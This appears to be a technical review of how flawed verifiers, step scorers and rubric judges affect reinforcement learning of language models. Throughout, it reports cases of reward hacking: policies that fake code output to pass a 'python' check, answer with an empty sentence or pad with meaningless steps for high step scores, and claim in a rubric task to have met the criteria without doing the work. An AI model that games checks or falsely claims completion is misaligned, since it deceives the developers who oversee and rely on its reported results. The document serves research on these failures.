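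Reversing a whole group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens 20% of the time, the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the clean one and points the same way. Reversing individual solutions does more harm because it scrambles the ranking within the group. At a 10% error rate, J is 0.8 for both kinds of reversal, but the policy ended at 0.863 with individual reversals and 0.883 with group reversals, compared with 0.884 for exact tests. The 0.863 figure comes from only two runs.

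Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language-model judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision.

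That pattern looks like overoptimisation, but the evidence is limited. There was only one run per judge, and the judge's reward was measured on the training problems while the true score was measured on the evaluation problems. A late decline can also have other causes, since Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505 even though it was trained on the exact tests. The policy trained on the small judge still finished well above its starting point of 0.487, so training on that judge improved correctness overall.

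Other experiments with random errors were less reassuring. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In another, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

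An improvement during training doesn't always come from the check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The gain did not carry over to Llama or OLMo2 models. Researchers still dispute the cause, but some suspect that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Showing that an improvement came from the check therefore requires a comparison run with random rewards, and preferably a benchmark newer than the model.

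### Systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if, among equally correct solutions, it does not depend on the problem or the solution. A systematic error depends on some feature, such as a format or a keyword, which the policy can learn to produce or avoid. Real checkers make many systematic errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an audit that rewrites the reference answer without changing its meaning, so any rejection is a mistake. Trivial formatting, such as a trailing full stop or a new line, caused most of the mistakes.

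Egashira and colleagues compared several flaws in the check used for training on decimal sums. Training with an exact check raised accuracy from about 20% to between 85% and 90%.

| Flaw in the check | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Reverses verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
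| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau, at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse, to 0.6% |

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. The check that rejected English answers rejected almost every correct answer at the start, so J was close to zero. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other made the language detector misclassify its answers by inserting repetitive English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. The "python" check started with a very low false-positive rate, but training on it ruined the policy.

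The check accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and J couldn't fall below zero. A negative J therefore can't explain that collapse. More likely, the assumption of separate problems failed. Rather than just adding the word "python" to its usual working, the policy learned to write imitation code and make up the output. This was the easiest way to pass on sums it couldn't solve, and the habit probably spread to sums it could have solved. "Certainly" did less damage because the policy could write it and then do the arithmetic as before.

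Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage under an exact check of the outputs that contain a trigger. For example, in a group with two correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 1/3. They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common positive ones usually led to a plateau. Rare negative triggers tended to disappear, but rare positive ones could spread along with the correct behaviour and still cause a plateau.

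Errors in the answer key can also be systematic. The study that called noisy data destructive replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction method that assumes random errors did not help, even with the true error rates.

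### Leaky test suites

Egashira and colleagues studied checks with artificial flaws. Zhang studied weak programming tests whose flaws occur naturally, and which accept the same wrong programs every time. Before the experiment, Zhang registered 1.5 percentage points as the largest acceptable loss on new tasks. Training on the weak tests instead of the larger extra set led to a loss of 0.2 points. The upper 95% bound on that loss, over five runs with each set, was 0.75 points, well within the margin.

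False positives, meaning rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, were spread very unevenly across tasks. Zhang's audit before training had flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks as leaky. On those tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of all false positives. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests.

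This had little effect on average accuracy, probably because a correct program and a false positive in the same group earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. The untrained models already produced the wrong programs. On 9 of the 11 tasks that Zhang examined for this, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of the untrained models' false positives as of the trained models'. Longer runs of 800 steps in two other model families showed no increase in false positives, although one of those tests could have missed a modest increase.

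Training on the original tests may still do some harm on particular tasks. On leaky new tasks, it brought 1.6 points less improvement than training on the extra tests in the first model family, but 1.4 points more in the second. It inflated the training score much more clearly, producing a reward 8.4 points higher than training on the extra tests did, with no corresponding gain in accuracy. All these results come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

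### When a score cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it is completely safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

proxy(A) < proxy(B) but true(A) > true(B),

where each term is the policy's average reward. They give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not, as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room.

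That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, while policy B cleans only the attic. B has the higher proxy score (1 versus 0.9), but A has the higher true reward (1.9 versus 1). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of possible policies includes all small changes in probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Considering only policies with nearly maximal proxy scores doesn't help. For a finite list of policies, there is always a useful unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but finding it may require knowing the true reward.

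Purely random errors meet this strict condition. If the error rates are the same for all solutions, then

average pass rate = FPR + J × accuracy.

With a positive J, a policy can raise its pass rate only by becoming more accurate, unless the check accepts one kind of wrong solution more often than another. In that case, the policy can pass more often by making more errors of the kind the check accepts more often and fewer of the other kind, even if it also gives up a few correct solutions.

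The theorem shows only that such a change exists, and training may never find it. Zhang's leaky tests are hackable in this sense, yet they did no measurable harm on average. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. By that standard, the "python" policy hacked its reward, but the policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter judge did not, because it still finished above its starting point.

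### KL penalties and heavy tails

Both Zhang and Rad et al. trained without a KL penalty, which many other developers add to keep the policy close to where it started. The penalty limits how much accuracy can fall if it keeps the divergence very small. By Pinsker's inequality, accuracy on a problem can't change by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence from the starting policy in nats. At 0.02 nats accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points, but at 2 nats the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

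For larger changes, the outcome depends on the kind of error, as the formula for the ideal policy shows (initial probability times e^(score/β), up to a constant). Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and the check has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. The ideal policy's accuracy is then:

| β | Errors drawn afresh each time | Same solutions always misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 65% |
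| 0.5 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 82% |

In the last column, accuracy levels off at the check's precision on the initial solutions, as in best-of-N. The formula also implies that the ideal policy is more accurate than the initial one whenever J is positive on the initial solutions. But the calculation treats each problem separately, and a network that learns habits across many problems may not match the ideal policy.

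Rad and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty, some wrong solutions remain even if J is positive, and more remain when J is lower. Under the penalty, random errors can therefore lower final accuracy as well as slow progress towards it. If J is negative, the penalty prevents total collapse, but accuracy still declines.

Graded scores bring a further danger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses it by treating the score as true quality plus an error, with a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. If quality has no upper limit, the errors are independent of it, and both have light tails, so that extreme values are very rare, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach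 an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality.

Suppose that under the original policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, and that the high scores are all errors. A new policy can make scores above 1,000 appear once in a thousand outputs instead of once in a billion. This raises the average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only 0.013 nats. If the new policy instead makes scores above a million appear once in a million outputs, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00003 nats. Almost all outputs are as good or bad as before. If the scores were normally distributed with the same variance, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 1.5 nats.

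A score with a fixed maximum, such as a pass-or-fail check, can't fail in this way. Scores without a maximum may also be safe in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for strings of text that would score unusually high. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

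A KL penalty can fail even when errors have light tails, because real errors are rarely independent of quality. Suppose a scorer is exact on excellent and terrible outputs but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary outputs that were overrated by chance, even though the scorer is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality also explains why quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

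### Where the two sides agree

Both sides accept that J must be positive. Gupta and Joshi argue that users should measure a check's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the end of training as well as at the start. Overall accuracy is only a rough substitute for these rates. In one experiment they review, judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than before training, and judges with at least 92% improved it.

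The results are also compatible on which errors are tolerable. Training usually still works when the policy can't learn to trigger the errors, though it may take longer or end at a lower accuracy. A false positive that the policy can learn to trigger reliably is dangerous even if it is rare at first. The danger is greatest on problems the policy can't solve, where false positives are the only source of reward. None of the sources predicts that training will create correct solutions that the policy never samples, and Rad and colleagues' equation rules this out, since nothing changes when w is exactly 1.

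Researchers have not settled whether a developer should prefer a check with high precision or one with a high J. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues as recommending high precision and Rad and colleagues as recommending a high J. However, Plesner and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that their experiments can't separate the effects of false positives and false negatives, because swapping the two error rates leaves the learning signal essentially unchanged. Rad and colleagues' own results favour avoiding false positives when choosing between checks with equal J, but they tested this at only one value of J, with one model.

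## Step-by-step scorers as a training reward

An outcome verifier gives each solution a single reward, which doesn't identify where a long solution went wrong and provides no training signal on problems that the policy always fails. A step scorer could locate the error and reward partial progress on those problems, but it is a learned model whose errors the policy can learn to exploit. Results from using step scorers as rewards vary widely. One policy ended up writing a single empty sentence, while others beat policies trained on exact answers. Much depends on how the step scores are combined and on whether the reward also includes the final answer's correctness.

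### Training the scorer

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes a scorer trained on labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, up to the first mistake. For a wrong solution, the labels therefore provide one fact that the final answer doesn't, the location of the first error.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, cut solutions off after each step and had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each partial solution eight times. They labelled the step correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. Such a label shows whether the model can still reach the right answer, which it sometimes can even after a wrong step. If the model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, that mistake will be labelled correct with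 probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes combining such estimates with the verdicts of a language-model judge.

Scorers have become much better at finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step, a leading scorer had an F1 of 57.5 in early 2025. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole. The model checks each step in writing and then predicts whether the answer is correct, and its reward depends only on that prediction.

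### From step scores to one reward

A solution with n steps has n scores, r₁ to rₙ, which the developer has to combine into one reward. How to do this depends on what the scores mean. If each score estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, the last score already takes the earlier steps into account, so the reward can be rₙ. If each score judges only one step, a single bad step should give the whole solution a low reward, which suggests using the minimum or the product of the scores.

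The way step scores are combined also affects how long the policy's solutions become. Multiplying the scores gives a reward of 0.60 to a solution with ten steps scored 0.95 each and 0.90 to one with two such steps, so the policy benefits from writing fewer steps. Adding them gives the same solutions 9.5 and 1.9, so the policy benefits from writing more. Taking the minimum gives both solutions 0.95.

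### High rewards without correct answers

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of open scorers in *Reward Under Attack*. Skywork's scorers, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success, so the researchers used the last step's score. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter scorer is designed to find the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

They began with static tests, editing existing solutions or the accompanying questions and measuring how the score changed. The table shows the average change for the two 7-billion-parameter scorers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

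| Edit | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Make it wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Make it more concise | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Replace the question with another | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Delete the question | −0.20 | −0.07 |

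The first four edits leave the reasoning intact and, as they should, had little effect on either scorer's scores. The others damage the solution or separate it from its question, and their effect on the scores was uneven. The paper's discussion describes Skywork as better at detecting a replaced question, although the average drop was larger for Qwen. Searching directly for token strings that raise the scores of wrong solutions worked very well against the small Skywork scorer, slightly against the large one, and not at all against Qwen's.

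Tiwari and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only a scorer's output as the reward. With the small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.

With Qwen's scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy responded to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistake, so even the lowest step score is high. When all the responses are identical, GRPO also gives the policy no signal to change.

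To find out what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, the researchers rewrote the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME in different words, keeping the mathematics the same:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing the solutions removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the part that rephrasing removed to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't show better reasoning, since almost none of the answers were right. It may come from habits that rephrasing preserves, such as including more intermediate results. The comparison has no control with rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, though the static tests suggest that rephrasing would have little effect on the scores of ordinary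 solutions.

Those static tests found almost no sensitivity to style, so they did not predict that style would account for so much of the gain. Part of the reason may be that the tests used the larger Skywork scorer and the training run used the smaller one. The tests also made small changes to ordinary solutions, whereas training can push a style much further. For Qwen, the researchers used the same scorer in both experiments, but none of the eight edits removed the content of a solution, so the tests could not show that the scorer would accept an empty one. An audit set that included outputs like "Thought process:" might have shown this.

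The runs show that reward can rise without any improvement. They are weaker evidence that a step scorer destroys existing ability, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start. An exact check might not have helped much either, because even a check with a positive J can't reinforce correct solutions that the policy never writes. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a run with an exact check. Their conclusion that current scorers are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers" goes further than their evidence. Qwen's scorer detected more than fluency, since it lowered its score by an average of 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution.

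### Why sums reward easy steps

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the sum of the rewards from that point on, sometimes with later rewards discounted. Neither of these training runs summed the step scores this way. Suppose a scorer gives marks between −1 and 1, and a policy writes four steps for the pencil problem. The last two columns show each step's credit under a sum without discounting and under an alternative based on the minimum.

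| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need the number of pencils Maya has left. | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| We find the total first, then subtract. | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| 7 × 12 = 74. | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 74 − 15 = 59. | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

When the step scores are summed, the solution receives 0.8 even though it is wrong. If the policy stops after the second sentence, it receives 1.6. Four planning sentences get 3.2, the same as a correct four-step solution whose steps each score 0.8, and eight get 6.4. The policy can keep raising its reward by adding planning sentences without ever calculating anything.

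In 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of the step scores. One response opened with short steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Solve.", which scored above 0.9. The steps that followed were single words or emojis. They scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but every extra step still increased the total. The response's total reward was 146.42 points, while a correct answer was worth only 5.

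The policy's accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the summed scores added, it fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the training data. A fixed penalty for each step does not reliably fix this, because with a penalty of 0.1, a meaningless step that scores 0.2 still adds 0.1 to the total.

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two other remedies. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can never add to the reward. The other, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next one. Apart from the final step, which gets only the reward for a correct answer, the differences cancel:

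(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + rₙ₋₁ = r₁.

The total no longer depends on the number of steps. With both remedies, accuracy reached 31.4%, slightly higher than with training on correct answers alone. Adding a learned outcome scorer to the exact reward did not help, as one might expect when the exact answer is already available.

### Crediting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, a method that scores a solution by its worst step. That step and all the steps before it are credited with this score, and later steps get zero, as in the last column of the pencil example. Adding easy steps can't raise the minimum, and the credit stays within the range of a single score. The training reward also matches a common way of using step scores in best-of-N.

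In practice, PURE replaces each score with a weighted version,

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T),

and leaves the rest of the training program unchanged. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With T = 0.1, the value the researchers used, the line "7 × 12 = 74" gets 98% of the weight. The first three steps each end up with a credit of about −0.59, and the last one with almost zero.

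Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, and used it to train policies on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter policy specialised in mathematics collapsed at step 25, even when the reward included correct answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training was much more stable. The table shows the averages for three policies:

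| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Correct answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scorer only, using the minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scorer, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training with the step scorer alone roughly matched training with exact answers, and it took only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Adding exact answers for a tenth of the problems gave all three policies their best average. The largest improvement, from 49.3% to 53.3%, is less reliable than it looks because almost all of it comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Without AMC23, the averages would be 45.4% and 46.0%.

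The table reports the best checkpoint of each run, so it does not show what happened later. In the scorer-only run with the specialised 7-billion-parameter policy, the reward kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in all their experiments that relied only on the scorer, and consider it inevitable in that setting. A developer without reference labels would not know when to stop training.

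The late failure was the same one that Tiwari and colleagues later found with Qwen's scorer. The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if the solution ends there. Taking the minimum step score doesn't help, because an output with no real steps has no bad step to lower it.

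Cheng and colleagues' policy took longer to fail than Tiwari and colleagues', probably because it could already solve many of its training problems, so genuine solutions could earn high scores too. Cheng's specialised 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.8% of MATH-500 before training, whereas Tiwari's policy could solve almost none of its AIME problems.

Another failure came from the baseline, the average that the training program subtracts from each reward. When Cheng and colleagues calculated the baseline per step, it penalised solutions with many steps. The policy learned to put everything into one very long step, which left the scorer with no separate steps to judge. Calculating the baseline per token prevented this.

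Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems stopped the drift towards empty responses. The researchers chose these problems at random, so the policy probably couldn't tell which ones they were, and an empty response to any problem would risk losing that reward.

Exact answers did not prevent every collapse. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the answers for a tenth of the problems. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses passed the answer check because their final answers were right. Four steps later, accuracy fell sharply. Treating such responses as wrong helped little, because the policy began producing kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

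### Using the scorer only to find the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave the scorer a narrower role. A correct answer earns 1, whatever its step scores are. If the answer is wrong, the method uses the scorer to find the first faulty step, and the steps before it earn 0.5. A step counts as faulty if its score is below 0.8, a threshold the researchers chose using ProcessBench, and the size of the score doesn't otherwise matter.

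Wrong solutions often start well. In a sample of 3,000, 88% contained at least one correct step, and on average the first error came after 34% of the steps. The researchers also took the policy's wrong solutions to 30 AIME problems, cut them off just before the first error, and had the policy continue from there. It reached the right answer this way on 8 problems that it had previously failed in all 32 attempts. However, it made 32 attempts from each shortened solution, so it had far more chances than before.

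Suppose all eight solutions in a group are wrong, but the first third of each is sound. With an outcome reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. With first-error credit, the sound steps earn 0.5 and the rest earn 0, so each solution's average reward is 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.17. Subtracting this average gives the sound part an advantage of +0.33 and the rest −0.17, so the policy learns to keep the opening and change what follows.

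Liu and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on correct answers alone, and with a mixed reward that added the average step score to the reward for a correct answer. All the methods that used step scores had the same scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was also the one that led Tiwari and colleagues' policy to write its empty sentence. The figures are average accuracy over eight benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
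|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Correct answers only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Correct answers mixed with average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Correct answers plus first-error credit | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Mixing the step scores into the reward lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but using the same scores only to find the first error raised it by 1.4 to 1.9 points across the three policies.

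The policy also learned to exploit this method. The program recognised steps by markers such as "Step 3", so the policy could split a large faulty step into many small ones and get credit for those before the mistake. Its solutions became longer and more fragmented. Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit for the last stretch of the sound part, equal in length to the question. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy. It should also remove the credit for a single empty sentence, which is shorter than most questions. The researchers admit that the method still depends on the step markers and that the length of the cut is a rule of thumb.

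Other researchers have also restricted the scorer's influence. *VeriGate* (2026) presents the central difficulty as adding step-level feedback without losing the reliability of the outcome verifier. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that use step scores only to compare solutions that reach the correct answer. Under these methods, an empty response gets no reward, but padding a correct solution may still increase its reward.

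*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses step scores to select solutions for training, but not in the reward. This worked better than GRPO with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. When the average step score was part of the reward, the policy produced increasingly long, repetitive solutions.

Developers can also phase the scorer out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing AI agent trained with a judge that scores each turn. When the judge's scores kept a fixed weight in the reward, they kept rising after update 30 while the quality of the results declined. The program cut off 44.1% of the agent's attempts before they finished, compared with 0.3% when the reward depended only on the outcome.

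Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 avoided the decline. On three of the four task types, the average score was about the same as with the outcome reward alone (0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, the agent improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050. The researchers chose this schedule after seeing when the earlier run went wrong, so a new task would need its own pilot run.

### The dispute over step scorers

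*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, lists step scorers among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek's researchers found step scorers useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. They add that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

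Later results support the first objection. Liu and colleagues' policy exploited the markers that separated its steps, and Cheng and colleagues' policy merged all its steps into one. The higher ProcessBench scores suggest that the labelling problem has become less severe, although that benchmark tests scorers only on a fixed set of solutions.

On reward hacking, there is evidence on both sides. The experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues agree with DeepSeek when the scorer is the only source of reward. The main counterexample comes from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*. Their scorer estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is ln(1 − h(t)), and the sum over a solution with n steps is

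ln(1 − h(1)) + … + ln(1 − h(n)) = ln S,

where S is the probability that no step went wrong. During the scorer's training, S has to match whether the final answer was correct. Four steps with an h of 0.05 each give S = 0.95⁴, or 0.81, and a total reward of −0.21. No step can earn more than zero, so adding steps never increases the total.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy without the answers to its training problems. Its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 48.5%, compared with 42.2% for PURE and 36.9% for an ordinary step scorer. With the ordinary scorer, the reward rose while the policy's output became repetitive and its accuracy declined. Adding exact answers to the new method's training raised its average only to 49.7%. Small test sets make these averages imprecise. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, for example, the policy solved 13 when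 trained without exact answers and 10 when trained with them.

This result weakens the claim that reward hacking is inevitable but doesn't show that the method is immune to it. An empty opening sentence with an h of 0.01 would earn −0.01, more than the −0.21 for the genuine four-step solution. Zhang, Shan and colleagues report no collapse of this kind, but nothing in the formula prevents it. Their scorer was trained on solutions labelled by their final answers, so the method still depends on known answers, though not for the problems used to train the policy.

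DeepSeek's finding that step-by-step scorers work for ranking responses is consistent with their failure as a training reward. When a scorer accepts any response above a pass mark, false positives (wrong responses that it accepts) only limit the accuracy of best-of-N selection, but training can make a rare false positive the policy's usual response.

The objection about computation is harder to assess. Liu and colleagues report that their scorer increased the time per training step by only about 10%, and they did not retrain it during the run. But the successful policies had at most 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. None of these experiments shows whether the gains would carry over to a model of that size.

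## Rubric-based judges as a training reward

Most of the successful step-scorer rewards in mathematics also relied on known answers. Medical advice and scientific explanations rarely have an answer key, so developers often reward a policy for meeting a written rubric instead. Such a reward can go wrong if the judge misapplies a criterion or if the rubric leaves out something that matters.

### From verdicts to a reward

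Each criterion has a weight, and the judge gives a yes or no on whether the response meets it. Desirable features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weight of desirable features present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight,

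ignoring the minus signs. Suppose a parent asks at what age children tend to get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that young children have looser ligaments | 3 | No | Yes |
| Contains a false medical claim | −2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7 | (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8 |

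Answer A gives only the age range. Answer B adds the explanation but also falsely says that the injury usually needs surgery. The judge applies the rubric correctly, but B gets the higher reward because of an error in the rubric, which gives the explanation more weight than the false claim. If the judge also overlooked the false claim, that judge error would raise B's reward to 1.0.

Some developers subtract the weight of any faults and divide by only the positive weights, which gives scores of 0.625 and 0.75. The two versions of the score differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

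### Credit for claiming to meet the rubric

Judges can make crude errors. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that had to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in physics, under an unusual constraint. The policy responded that the derivation was complete, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response 1.000. A policy with a different training history actually attempted the derivation and scored 0.648.

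After 600 steps, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses. The researchers had the same judge regrade these with a one-sentence instruction not to give credit for mere claims, and the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The first policy was initially trained to imitate answers that a larger model wrote with the rubric in view, which may be why its responses talk about the criteria. The added instruction exposed most of the gaming, but the researchers could write it only once they knew what to look for.

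### A weak judge and a strong one

To distinguish real improvement from gaming, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and on science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge in each case, keeping all other training settings identical. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

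Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria have weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and all three panel members reject the 3 and one of the 1s, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
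|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
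| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

HealthBench is a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and only the two medical policies were tested on it. The researchers say the weak-judge policy lost a quarter of its HealthBench gain after step 200, but the loss calculated from their published scores is about a fifth. The policy still finished well above its starting score. The panel's score for this policy also rose, from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The exploitation rates of larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

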